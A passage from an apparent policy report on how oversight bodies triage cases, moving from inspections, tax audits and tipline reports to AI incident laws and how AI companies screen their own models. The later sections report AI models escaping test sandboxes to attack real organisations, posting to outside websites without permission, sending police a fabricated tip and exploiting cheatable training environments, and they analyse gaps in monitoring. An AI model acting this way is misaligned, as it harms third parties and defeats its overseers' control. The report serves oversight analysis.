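A minor violation, such as a building defect, counts as one point, and a violation that can directly cause illness, such as poor refrigeration, counts as five. The restaurants chosen by the algorithms had about 50% more violation points than those the inspectors chose, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit them. If inspectors choose half of the restaurants they visit, their office gets only about half of the possible gain.

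The simple average did almost as well as the algorithm that used Yelp data. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference between them, but an agency with records of its past inspections can evidently improve its choices without advanced software.

In a 2022 draft of the study, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that ignoring the list brought other benefits, such as shorter drives or visits to restaurants that were long overdue for one. Dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain the inspectors' choices either, because the city had not told them that an algorithm chose some of the restaurants. They seem to have trusted their own rules of thumb. In the published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other goals, but did not get better results.

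The comparison has some weaknesses. Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, so the results depend on which ones they chose. Some inspectors may also have ranked restaurants by convenience, because the city had asked for the order in which they planned to visit them. Recorded violations depend partly on how strict the previous inspector was, so an algorithm trained on them may send inspectors back to restaurants that once had a strict inspector.

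In the earlier evidence on automation bias, recruiters and bankers followed an AI's advice whether or not it discriminated, but Boston's inspectors often ignored advice that would have helped them. The inspectors could do this without effort by leaving a restaurant for another day, whereas it takes effort to reject a recommendation on the screen. An oversight office that buys triage software therefore also needs to decide when officials may depart from its ranking, and to record whether they find more problems when they do.

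The algorithms also gave high rankings to fewer chain restaurants and more restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. Some inspection departments are sensitive to such patterns, because a list that leads inspectors to more violations can also concentrate inspections on one group of owners.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, yet it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, based this estimate on about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood, then calculated the range in which the gap could fall given the errors in those estimates. Self-reported race, available from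 other official records for a subset of taxpayers, supported the method.

Much of the racial gap in audit rates arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. The selection of these claimants for audit is largely automated. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, so the gap was not simply due to more Black taxpayers claiming the credit.

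To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what audits of other taxpayers would have found. Ordinary audit records cover only the returns the IRS chose, but the agency also audits a random sample of taxpayers for research, almost line by line. With nearly 72,000 of these research audits, they could simulate different selection rules and see which taxpayers each would have selected.

The gap depended largely on the design of the IRS's main selection model for these claimants, which was built to find wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Suppose one taxpayer claims $3,000 for a child who doesn't qualify, and another hides business income and so avoids $12,000 in tax, of which $2,000 is a wrongly claimed credit. A model designed to find wrongly claimed credits ranks the first taxpayer higher, although the second owes four times as much. Among claimants, the people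 who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black, while returns from Black taxpayers appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

When the researchers simulated a model that looked for all unpaid tax, Black claimants faced fewer audits than others, and the audits found more unpaid tax. Each audit also cost more, because checking a business takes longer than asking for proof of a child's address. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by post and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't answer. Even an audit that costs the agency little can therefore be expensive for a poor family, whose refund is usually frozen in the meantime.

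The choice of target did not explain the whole gap. Black claimants overclaimed credits more often, but not enough to account for their audit rate. Missing data may have contributed. The software uses official records to check whether a child is the taxpayer's, and those records more often lacked the Social Security numbers of Black and Hispanic fathers, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). When a father's number is missing, his claim is harder to verify even if it is correct.

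The IRS acknowledged the problem in 2023 and cut the number of new audits focused on the credit from 183,607 to 86,521 in a year. It also introduced a new scoring model and began testing two more, one of them aimed at business expenses. Halving the audits spares many families, but the ratio between groups stays the same unless the selection changes. TIGTA found in May 2025 that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the gap, so the agency had no agreed way to tell whether its new models were good enough.

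AI regulators could create a similar problem by designing their software to look for whatever is easiest to check. Missing documents are easy to find and may be most common at small firms without a legal department. Officials using software that looks for them would inspect those firms first, even if a large company with complete paperwork were doing far more harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

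A similar kind of selection had much worse consequences in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used a risk model from 2013 to check applications for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing on parliamentary documents and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

The model compared each application with past ones that officials had classified as correct or incorrect. It gave points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and added them up to a risk score. The system automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official, who could label them as fraudulent but got no explanation for the scores.

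A reviewer in that position can't check how the system reached its score. Officials who saw only a high score couldn't have known to discount it when it came partly from a foreign passport, and they might have read an ordinary mistake as a sign of fraud. The model also included an algorithm that adjusted itself over time. If it learned from the officials' verdicts, their suspicions would have raised the scores of similar families later.

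The authorities also had a financial motive to find fraud, because they had to recover enough money to pay for their anti-fraud work. Families lost their benefits and had to repay large sums at once over errors as small as a missing signature. When parents asked what they had done wrong, officials often refused to explain. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

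The risk model caused only part of this. Amnesty International also blames harsh laws, rigid courts and officials who ignored warnings, and some of the worst profiling was done without a model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The government denied that asking about Dutch citizenship amounted to using nationality as a risk factor, but Amnesty International rejects that denial.

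Human review was nominally in place throughout, but it gave families little protection because reviewers lacked the evidence to disagree with the score and their employer gained when they agreed with it. People flagged by an AI company's screening system could face the same problem if reviewers see a risk score without reasons and the company risks more by missing a case than by closing an account.

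### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Inspectors decide where to go, but many agencies must handle whatever others send them. US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they know of to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation, runs the CyberTipline, works out which police agency should handle each case and passes it on.

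The CyberTipline received about 36.2 million reports in 2023. Around 92% of them involved other countries, according to KTVZ. That leaves about 2.9 million for the United States, or roughly 47,000 for each of its 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children.

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Stanford Internet Observatory, examines why the police struggle with this volume. It draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. The researchers report in Lawfare that officers feel unable to tell which reports matter most. Officers spend time on cases that turn out to be unimportant and worry that they overlook reports that would have led them to a child in danger.

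Two reports can look almost identical, each with an account name, an IP address and one image. One user may have shared a widely circulated picture as a tasteless joke or in outrage, while the other abuses children. The platform often has more information, such as whether the user also messaged minors, but the police see only what it puts in the report. One easy improvement proposed in the study is for platforms to label widely shared memes as such.

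Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* attributes the system's problems to low-quality reports from many platforms, slow technological progress at NCMEC and legal limits on what NCMEC and the police may do. One of those limits affects automated reports. Platforms detect known images by comparing digital fingerprints, and many report a match without anyone looking at the file. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that police need a warrant to open a file if nobody at the platform had viewed it. Skipping a check that takes a moderator a few seconds can therefore delay an investigator by days.

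NCMEC sorts the reports by using digital fingerprints to recognise images it has seen before, and by separating reports with enough information for an investigation from those without it. It has also begun to let platforms bundle reports about the same viral image. This is one reason the number of reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024, although NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in them.

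The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the amount of crime. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an analysis of platforms' disclosures, found that reports had grown steadily over a decade, largely in line with the number of social media accounts. It found no sudden explosion of abuse, though it agrees that the volume has brought NCMEC close to breaking point. New reporting duties also change the figures. According to NCMEC, reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, after a law required platforms to report it for the first time. The tipline also received more than 3,000 reports of sadistic exploitation that year. These extremely serious cases arrive through the same channel as millions of copies of old images.

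### How penalties produce weak reports

Platforms risk a fine if they don't report illegal material they know about, but face no fine for a false alarm. Shelby Grossman of the Stanford team told reporters that this leads platforms to report borderline content, such as images that police believe clearly show adults, according to KTVZ.

The incentive can be strong. If a report costs $5 to file, and failing to report an illegal image brings a $500,000 fine one time in a hundred, the expected penalty for each unreported illegal image is $5,000. The platform then saves money on average by reporting anything with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being illegal. At half an hour per report, police could spend 500 hours on the weakest of these reports to find one real case, and the platform doesn't pay for that time.

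American banks must file a suspicious activity report, normally within 30 days, when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or certain other crimes. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of them from banks and other financial firms in the 2023 fiscal year.

Most of the sorting happens inside the banks. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. Their software produced about 16 million alerts, from which staff filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, investigators asked questions about a median of 4% of the reports. Banks have an interest in making the reporting duty look wasteful, and a report can be useful without follow-up, because investigators also search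 the database for names they already know. Still, banks can't learn to write better reports if they rarely hear what became of the ones they filed.

The economist Előd Takáts called this problem "crying wolf" in a 2011 paper. In his model, higher fines at first produce more useful reports, but beyond some point banks report transactions they barely suspect, and the authorities can no longer pick out the serious ones. He proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report to cover some of the cost of reading it.

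FinCEN has mainly tried to cope with the volume of filings. It runs automated rules on new ones every day to pick out some for its analysts, and leaves the rest in a database that police and other agencies can search. This works fairly well for money laundering, because an old report can still help when its subject turns up in a later investigation, but it would work badly for reports about an AI agent that is causing damage now.

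### Duties to report AI incidents

Laws in the EU, California and New York now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but the offices that receive the reports have little experience with them so far.

| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | Where the report goes | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | With the rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
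| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty, already in force under Article 55 of the AI Act, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice that many of them have signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm.

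No official total exists yet for any of these duties. California's office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, shortly after New York's duty begins. The AI Act sets no date for publishing a count.

The number of reports will depend mostly on what counts as an incident, which varies widely between laws. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. That last category could be large. If a hiring tool used by 500 businesses turns out to discriminate, its provider might have to report one incident or 500, depending on how authorities interpret the rule. To limit duplicates, providers that already report under comparable EU rules, such as those for medical devices, have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

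A national authority that receives such a report has seven days to take appropriate measures. If each report takes one person three days, a team of five can handle about eight a week. A single faulty product with many customers could generate more reports than that, and the team would have to choose which deadlines to miss unless it could group the reports, as NCMEC does with viral images.

California's definition is much narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model or loss of control over it, but only if someone is injured or dies. Deception by a model to get around its developer's safety controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face might not have met this definition,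 since nobody is known to have been hurt.

California officials are more likely to receive too few reports than too many. Whom a report is about matters more than the size of the penalty for not filing it. A platform or a bank reports its customers and loses little if it reports too many, whereas an AI developer reports its own failure, which can bring an investigation, lawsuits and bad publicity. California's maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report is $1 million per violation. If reporting an incident would cost the company $20 million in lost business, the fine alone won't persuade it to report, even if it is sure to be caught. California keeps the reports confidential, which makes reporting less risky, but the incident may still become public later.

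OSHA has long relied on similar reports, as it uses employers' own injury figures to decide which of them to inspect. Research reviewed by Johnson and colleagues finds that smaller employers are less likely to report injuries, and that minor injuries go unreported more often than serious ones. OSHA therefore checks the injury logs of a random sample of employers and imposes large fines for false figures. These audits have found little misreporting. An AI regulator with access to developers' internal incident logs could run the same check by comparing perhaps a few dozen logs a year with the reports it had received. This would take much less work than reading the conversations themselves.

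### Learning from outcomes

The agencies that improved how they chose cases did so because they learned the outcomes of many cases. OSHA had injury figures for years after an inspection, Boston's inspectors counted violations on the spot, and the IRS had its 72,000 random audits. Nobody has comparable data for AI. About a dozen developers make the largest models, serious public incidents are few, and officials never learn of most harm that occurs in conversations.

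Officials therefore cannot yet build software that predicts which developer will have the next serious incident, though they hardly need it for so few companies. Prediction is more promising for deployments. Suppose an authority reviews 200 randomly chosen deployments a year and finds that 10% break the rules. After five years it would have about 100 confirmed violations, probably too few for a sophisticated model but enough to show which sectors have the most violations. For companies it had visited more than once, it would also have a record of past violations, the only data that Boston's simple algorithm used.

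Inspection records are useful for training an algorithm only if inspectors recognise violations. New York City missed possible violations when it checked companies' hiring tools, so an algorithm trained on those checks would have treated these cases as compliant and steered inspectors away from similar companies. A regulator would do better to have a second team re-examine some of its early cases before training an algorithm on them.

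Developers replace their models often, so records of a company's behavior, such as whether it fixes problems reported to it, should stay useful longer than test results for one version of a model.

Companies can also learn how a selection rule works and adapt to it. The IRS keeps its criteria confidential for this reason, and Elzayn and colleagues had to leave some of them out of their paper. An agency can do this and still tell the reviewing official why a case was selected, which the Dutch authorities failed to do. An outside auditor can also check the criteria without publishing them, as researchers did with American tax audits. However, the IRS had used software to choose taxpayers for many years before anyone measured the gap.

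## How AI companies screen their own systems' activity

Only the companies that build AI models hold large records of automated triage of AI conversations and agent runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of the totals, mostly since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. These figures largely cover the companies' own testing, training and internal use of AI, with much less on the public's conversations with chatbots.

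### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began checking whether its model, Claude, had ever reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off. The company had kept transcripts, which record what a model writes and does during a run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how it searched the transcripts of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access.

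By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. In each test, Claude was told that it had no internet access and was asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, it got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

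People could not have done this search in a day. At five minutes per run, one person would have needed about six years, and five minutes is far too short for runs that involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic could at first reach two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had seen it. The company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If it had sampled one run in ten, the chance of including at least one of the six runs would have been slightly under 50%.

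### The transcripts that the first search left out

In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, when it found a set that the July search had missed. Claude had internet access in these runs too. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and a more accurate screen would still have missed it in July because the transcript was not among those searched. The share of all bad items that a screen finds is the share that reaches it multiplied by the share of those that it flags. A screen that receives 60% of the bad items and flags 95% of those finds 57% of the total. Raising the 95% to 99% would add about two percentage points, while raising the 60% to 80% would add 19. A company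 that tests only the accuracy of its screen could spend a lot of effort on the smaller gain.

Anthropic then searched far more widely, as a later account from Anthropic describes. It gathered roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations on subjects other than cybersecurity, training runs, and the logs of agents that had worked for other agents. The search had two stages:

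1. Software scanned all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as severe.

The first stage looked for something that an attack over the internet would normally leave behind, which is easier for simple software than recognising the attack itself. It still left 9.2 million transcripts, far too many for people to review. At five minutes each, they would take about 380 people a year. The four incidents comprised seven runs, so bad transcripts were even rarer than bad exchanges in the earlier example of a company with a billion exchanges a day.

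### How much the wider search proves

The search found the four known incidents again, which was a useful check, similar to catching planted test cases. But finding four out of four is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 47%. The search's designers also knew what the four incidents looked like, which probably made these incidents easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

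Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside wouldn't reliably show how many incidents the search misses either. Even if reviewers read 3,000 and found no incidents, up to 0.1% of the transcripts, or 472,000, could still contain one. Planting several hundred invented incidents of different kinds would give a much better estimate.

The result also covers only severe cases of one type. It does not rule out less serious incidents, and Anthropic reported several in October.

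Anthropic has since tested its monitors on the three incidents it found in July. A new monitor that blocks actions while a test is running caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity screens Anthropic applies to Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have stopped all three incidents, and the screens on its coding product would have stopped two. A new set of monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed one. Three cases are too few to rank these tools, and a monitor built after an incident has an advantage in detecting it.

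The tests suggest that existing screens could have prevented much of the harm if they had been switched on. Anthropic deliberately ran the models without them to measure what the models could do on their own. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it removes a safeguard from the models whose behaviour the company knows least about.

The company also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that the July account had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. An official who closed the case based on the July account would have recorded the incidents as mainly operational failures.

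### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures for a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. The system had checked tens of millions of runs over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which two internal teams reviewed. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as a model that consistently pursues a hidden plan.

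A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. Two or three people could read them all carefully, so the volume should not have overwhelmed reviewers. The low number could mean that the agents behave well or that the threshold for an alert is too high. The absence of top-level alerts is also ambiguous, since a system that can't recognise a hidden plan would not raise any.

OpenAI did have one outside check on the monitor. It had flagged every worrying interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. How reassuring this is depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, the monitor probably catches more than 86% of such cases, but if there were three, it could catch as few as 37%. Employees also report only what they notice, so the comparison can't test the monitor on problems that are hard for people to see.

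Monitoring of this kind is expensive. In August, OpenAI announced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. The company also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

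For an agent run that costs $5 in computing, a 20% surcharge pays for $1 of automated monitoring. The same dollar would pay a reviewer who costs $50 an hour for 72 seconds of work. Automated monitoring is therefore cheap compared with human review, but it is still a large expense for a company that spends billions on computing, and the total rises with every run. The 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI considers riskiest, and checking an ordinary chat might cost much less.

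### Activity that no screen checked

Anthropic found an even larger gap in its screening elsewhere in the company. It screens traffic with classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026.

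A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers received no flags from these platforms, but they would also have received none if there had been nothing to find. The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could screen them later.

Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Employees read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly worrying misuse, although a handful of conversations dealt with knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

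So people read 92 transcripts to reach a judgement about 133 million exchanges. Automated triage made that possible, and the order of the steps was sensible because staff read every transcript that had no innocent explanation. But the random sample had only 30 transcripts. Even if none of them was harmful, nearly 10% of the red-teaming transcripts, or about 35, could still be. Sonnet 5 had flagged all 92 transcripts, so reading them could not reveal anything it had missed.

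Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that it probably has similar gaps it doesn't know about. Its first risk report, in February, did not cover the contractor platforms and rated the danger from its models as very low while the gap was still open. The company has since raised that rating to low. An official who relied on the February report would have been misinformed, even though nobody had lied.

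OpenAI had gaps as well. METR reported in October 2026 that part of the company's internal AI activity had gone unmonitored.

| Activity | Searched | Flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests and training | 481 million transcripts | 9.2 million, sent to Claude | Four incidents, all known already |
| Anthropic's contractors | 133 million exchanges | 1,197 transcripts, of which staff read 92 | No clearly concerning misuse |
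| OpenAI's coding agents | Tens of millions of runs | About 1,000 moderate alerts, sent to staff | None at the highest level |

The share of items flagged varies enormously between these searches, but this doesn't show which company's models behave better. Anthropic's first stage flagged any transcript with signs of internet access and passed it to another automated check, so it was acceptable for nearly all of its flags to be wrong. OpenAI's alerts went to people, who need a much shorter list.

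### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic also screens its models' training environments. Each one is a task, such as fixing a piece of software, with an automatic score that rewards the model for doing well. If a model can get a high score by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic's software flags environments that appear to allow cheating, and a person then has to decide whether each flag is correct.

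By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and unfixed problems were accumulating. In April, it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

This is one of the few documented cases in which an AI company stopped the flow of new material because its review process could not keep up. An outside regulator would find that much harder, because it cannot control how many flags or incident reports arrive the way Anthropic controls how many environments it makes.

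In addition to the backlog, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This is consistent with the experiments on people who review a machine's output, in which reviewers who saw many false alarms became reluctant to believe a real one. Alternatively, the reviewers may have understood the flags but disagreed about what counts as a flaw. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make them more precise. Greater precision should help because a stricter standard for dismissal means more work on every false alarm.

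### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. It had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a police website that collects information about unsolved killings, and Claude filled in the form there as though it might know something about the case.

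Anthropic discovered its AI model's fake murder tip on 28 September and told Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The call to the police came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have covered only the last nine days, so Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit. Such a deadline does not push companies to look for incidents sooner. It may even discourage them from looking, since they have nothing to report until they find something.

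The tip did little harm because the police website marked it as spam, so it never reached the centre that examines tips. This was luck for Anthropic, which had no control over the filter. The police did not know that an AI had written the tip until Anthropic told them. They could then find it quickly in their records, but only because they knew what to look for.

The case also shows a weakness in choosing what to monitor by how dangerous a model is. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from Anthropic's most capable model, and filling in web forms doesn't sound risky, so an office with limited time would reasonably have looked first at the most powerful models and at cybersecurity tests. The harm came from where the form went, which someone could have checked in advance by looking at what kinds of website the test might select.

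After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the automated process that had sent it and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the terms defined at the start of this report, the cutoff replaces oversight with control. It works immediately, but while it is in place Anthropic cannot test how Claude behaves on the real internet.

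### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI had flagged and banned a ChatGPT account linked to the attacker. It did not alert the police because it judged that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so.

The screen had flagged the account, so better screening would have made no difference here. The failure, if it was one, came when people had to decide whether to escalate. That decision is harder than it looks in hindsight. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and one of the users will go on to attack somebody. If the company reports all of them and the police spend two hours on each, ten officers will work full time on the reports, and they may still not recognise the one attacker. The police will also have looked into the private conversations of 9,999 other people,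 including novelists and people in distress.

Still, a company that reports only clear and immediate threats will miss people whose plans are vague or who don't describe them to a chatbot. The police may also know things that the company doesn't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before, which might make an ambiguous conversation alarming. This is a good argument for reporting some cases that a company would not consider urgent by itself, provided that the police receive few enough of them to read. American police already struggle with the volume of reports of child sexual abuse material.

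Banning an account protects the company's service more than the public. A ban stops the person from using that account, but it also stops the company from seeing what they write there, and it doesn't warn anyone else. A ban alone is therefore a poor response when the concern is what a user may do offline.

These are decisions about public safety, and a private company made this one alone. An official could help without reading any conversations, for example by agreeing on the threshold with the company in advance and reviewing a random sample of the cases it chose not to report. At half an hour per case, one person could review 200 cases in about two and a half weeks. The official would also learn whether companies apply similar thresholds, which matters because a person's chance of being reported should not depend on which chatbot they use.

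### What companies choose to publish

Nearly all of these figures are public because a company decided to release them. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour observed over the previous six months. In one, an agent put files on the internet without asking the user, so that it would have a web page to cite. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the framework a step in the right direction, but noted that it remains "internal and voluntary".

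The announcement followed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Its agents had written to outside websites, including a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed its role the day after the researchers published their report.

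According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, would not clearly have required a report. Its deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and thousands of odd posts on a forgotten wiki are not obviously either. But a safety official would want to hear about agents that act on outside websites without permission, even when the damage is trivial.

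The outside researchers could find this incident because the agents had left traces on a public website, but nobody outside OpenAI could have found a similar incident on the company's own servers.

Voluntary disclosure also makes comparisons between companies misleading. Anthropic has reported four serious incidents after searching 481 million transcripts. A rival that had never searched would have reported none and would look safer. According to The Next Web, no competitor had published anything comparable to Anthropic's August account of its own failed safeguards. If officials or customers penalise the companies that disclose the most, companies will probably disclose less in future.

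Outsiders also prompted several of the discoveries. Anthropic began its July search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR. In April, it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had for weeks been using its models for purposes outside their assigned work. It ended their access within 90 minutes, so it could evidently act quickly once it knew where to look. An official's request for records can therefore be useful even before anyone reads the response, because the company has to find out what it has.

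### What officials would need in order to rely on company screening

An official who wants to rely on a company's screening should first ask for a list of every place where its models run, with the share of activity that each screen covers. The list would have to include public products, internal agents, training, contractors' platforms and tests by outside firms. Such a list would have made it easier to spot Anthropic's failures in the July search and on the contractor platforms, as well as the gaps at OpenAI. The company's description of its coverage isn't enough, because the company may not know that a screen is off. A simple check is to send a harmless test message through each channel and see whether it appears in the logs.

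The official also needs to know how much the screens miss, and none of the published figures establish this. To find out, the official, rather than the company, could write a set of planted cases. If the company's screens process 300 of them and flag 95%, the true sensitivity for cases of that kind is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of that figure. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changes the screen, the threshold or the model, which at present could mean every few months.

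Counts should cover each stage, including how many items a person read, how many flags reviewers dismissed and how many of those dismissals a second reader would reverse. The number of alerts alone doesn't show how carefully people investigated them. For each incident, the company should give the dates when it happened, when the company discovered it and when the company told those affected. In the Philadelphia case, those dates show that slow detection was a much bigger problem than slow reporting.

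Much of this is feasible for a small office. At half an hour each, one official could reread all 1,000 of OpenAI's moderate alerts in about three months, and the 1,197 transcripts flagged on Anthropic's contractor platforms in less than four. People can check the cases that screening flags even when they could never read all the activity being screened. But an office that checks only flagged cases depends entirely on the earlier stages to find them, so it would do better to reread a sample and use the remaining time to check how much activity is screened and whether the screening catches planted cases.

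Officials need the original transcripts to check any of this independently, so the company has to keep them long enough. Keeping them conflicts with privacy when they contain customers' conversations. The conflict is smaller for transcripts from tests, training and internal agents, where most of the known incidents occurred.

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period in which the four incidents occurred and can talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. Anthropic has promised METR as much time as it considers necessary, but an official could not rely on a promise the company can withdraw.

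## Proposals to narrow the task and add overseers

A law could give officials the access that METR has only by agreement, but their office would still need enough staff to use it. Some proposals reduce the work by exempting most models or companies from the rules. Others add overseers, such as private evaluators, inspectors who work inside the companies, or an international agency.

### Compute thresholds

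The easiest way to shorten an overseer's list is to exclude models trained with less than a set amount of compute. The EU sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set it at 10^26. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill on the subject, also uses 10^26.

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but no one can test what a model can do until it exists. The developer counts the compute at its own expense, and an official can check the figure against cloud bills or a count of chips.

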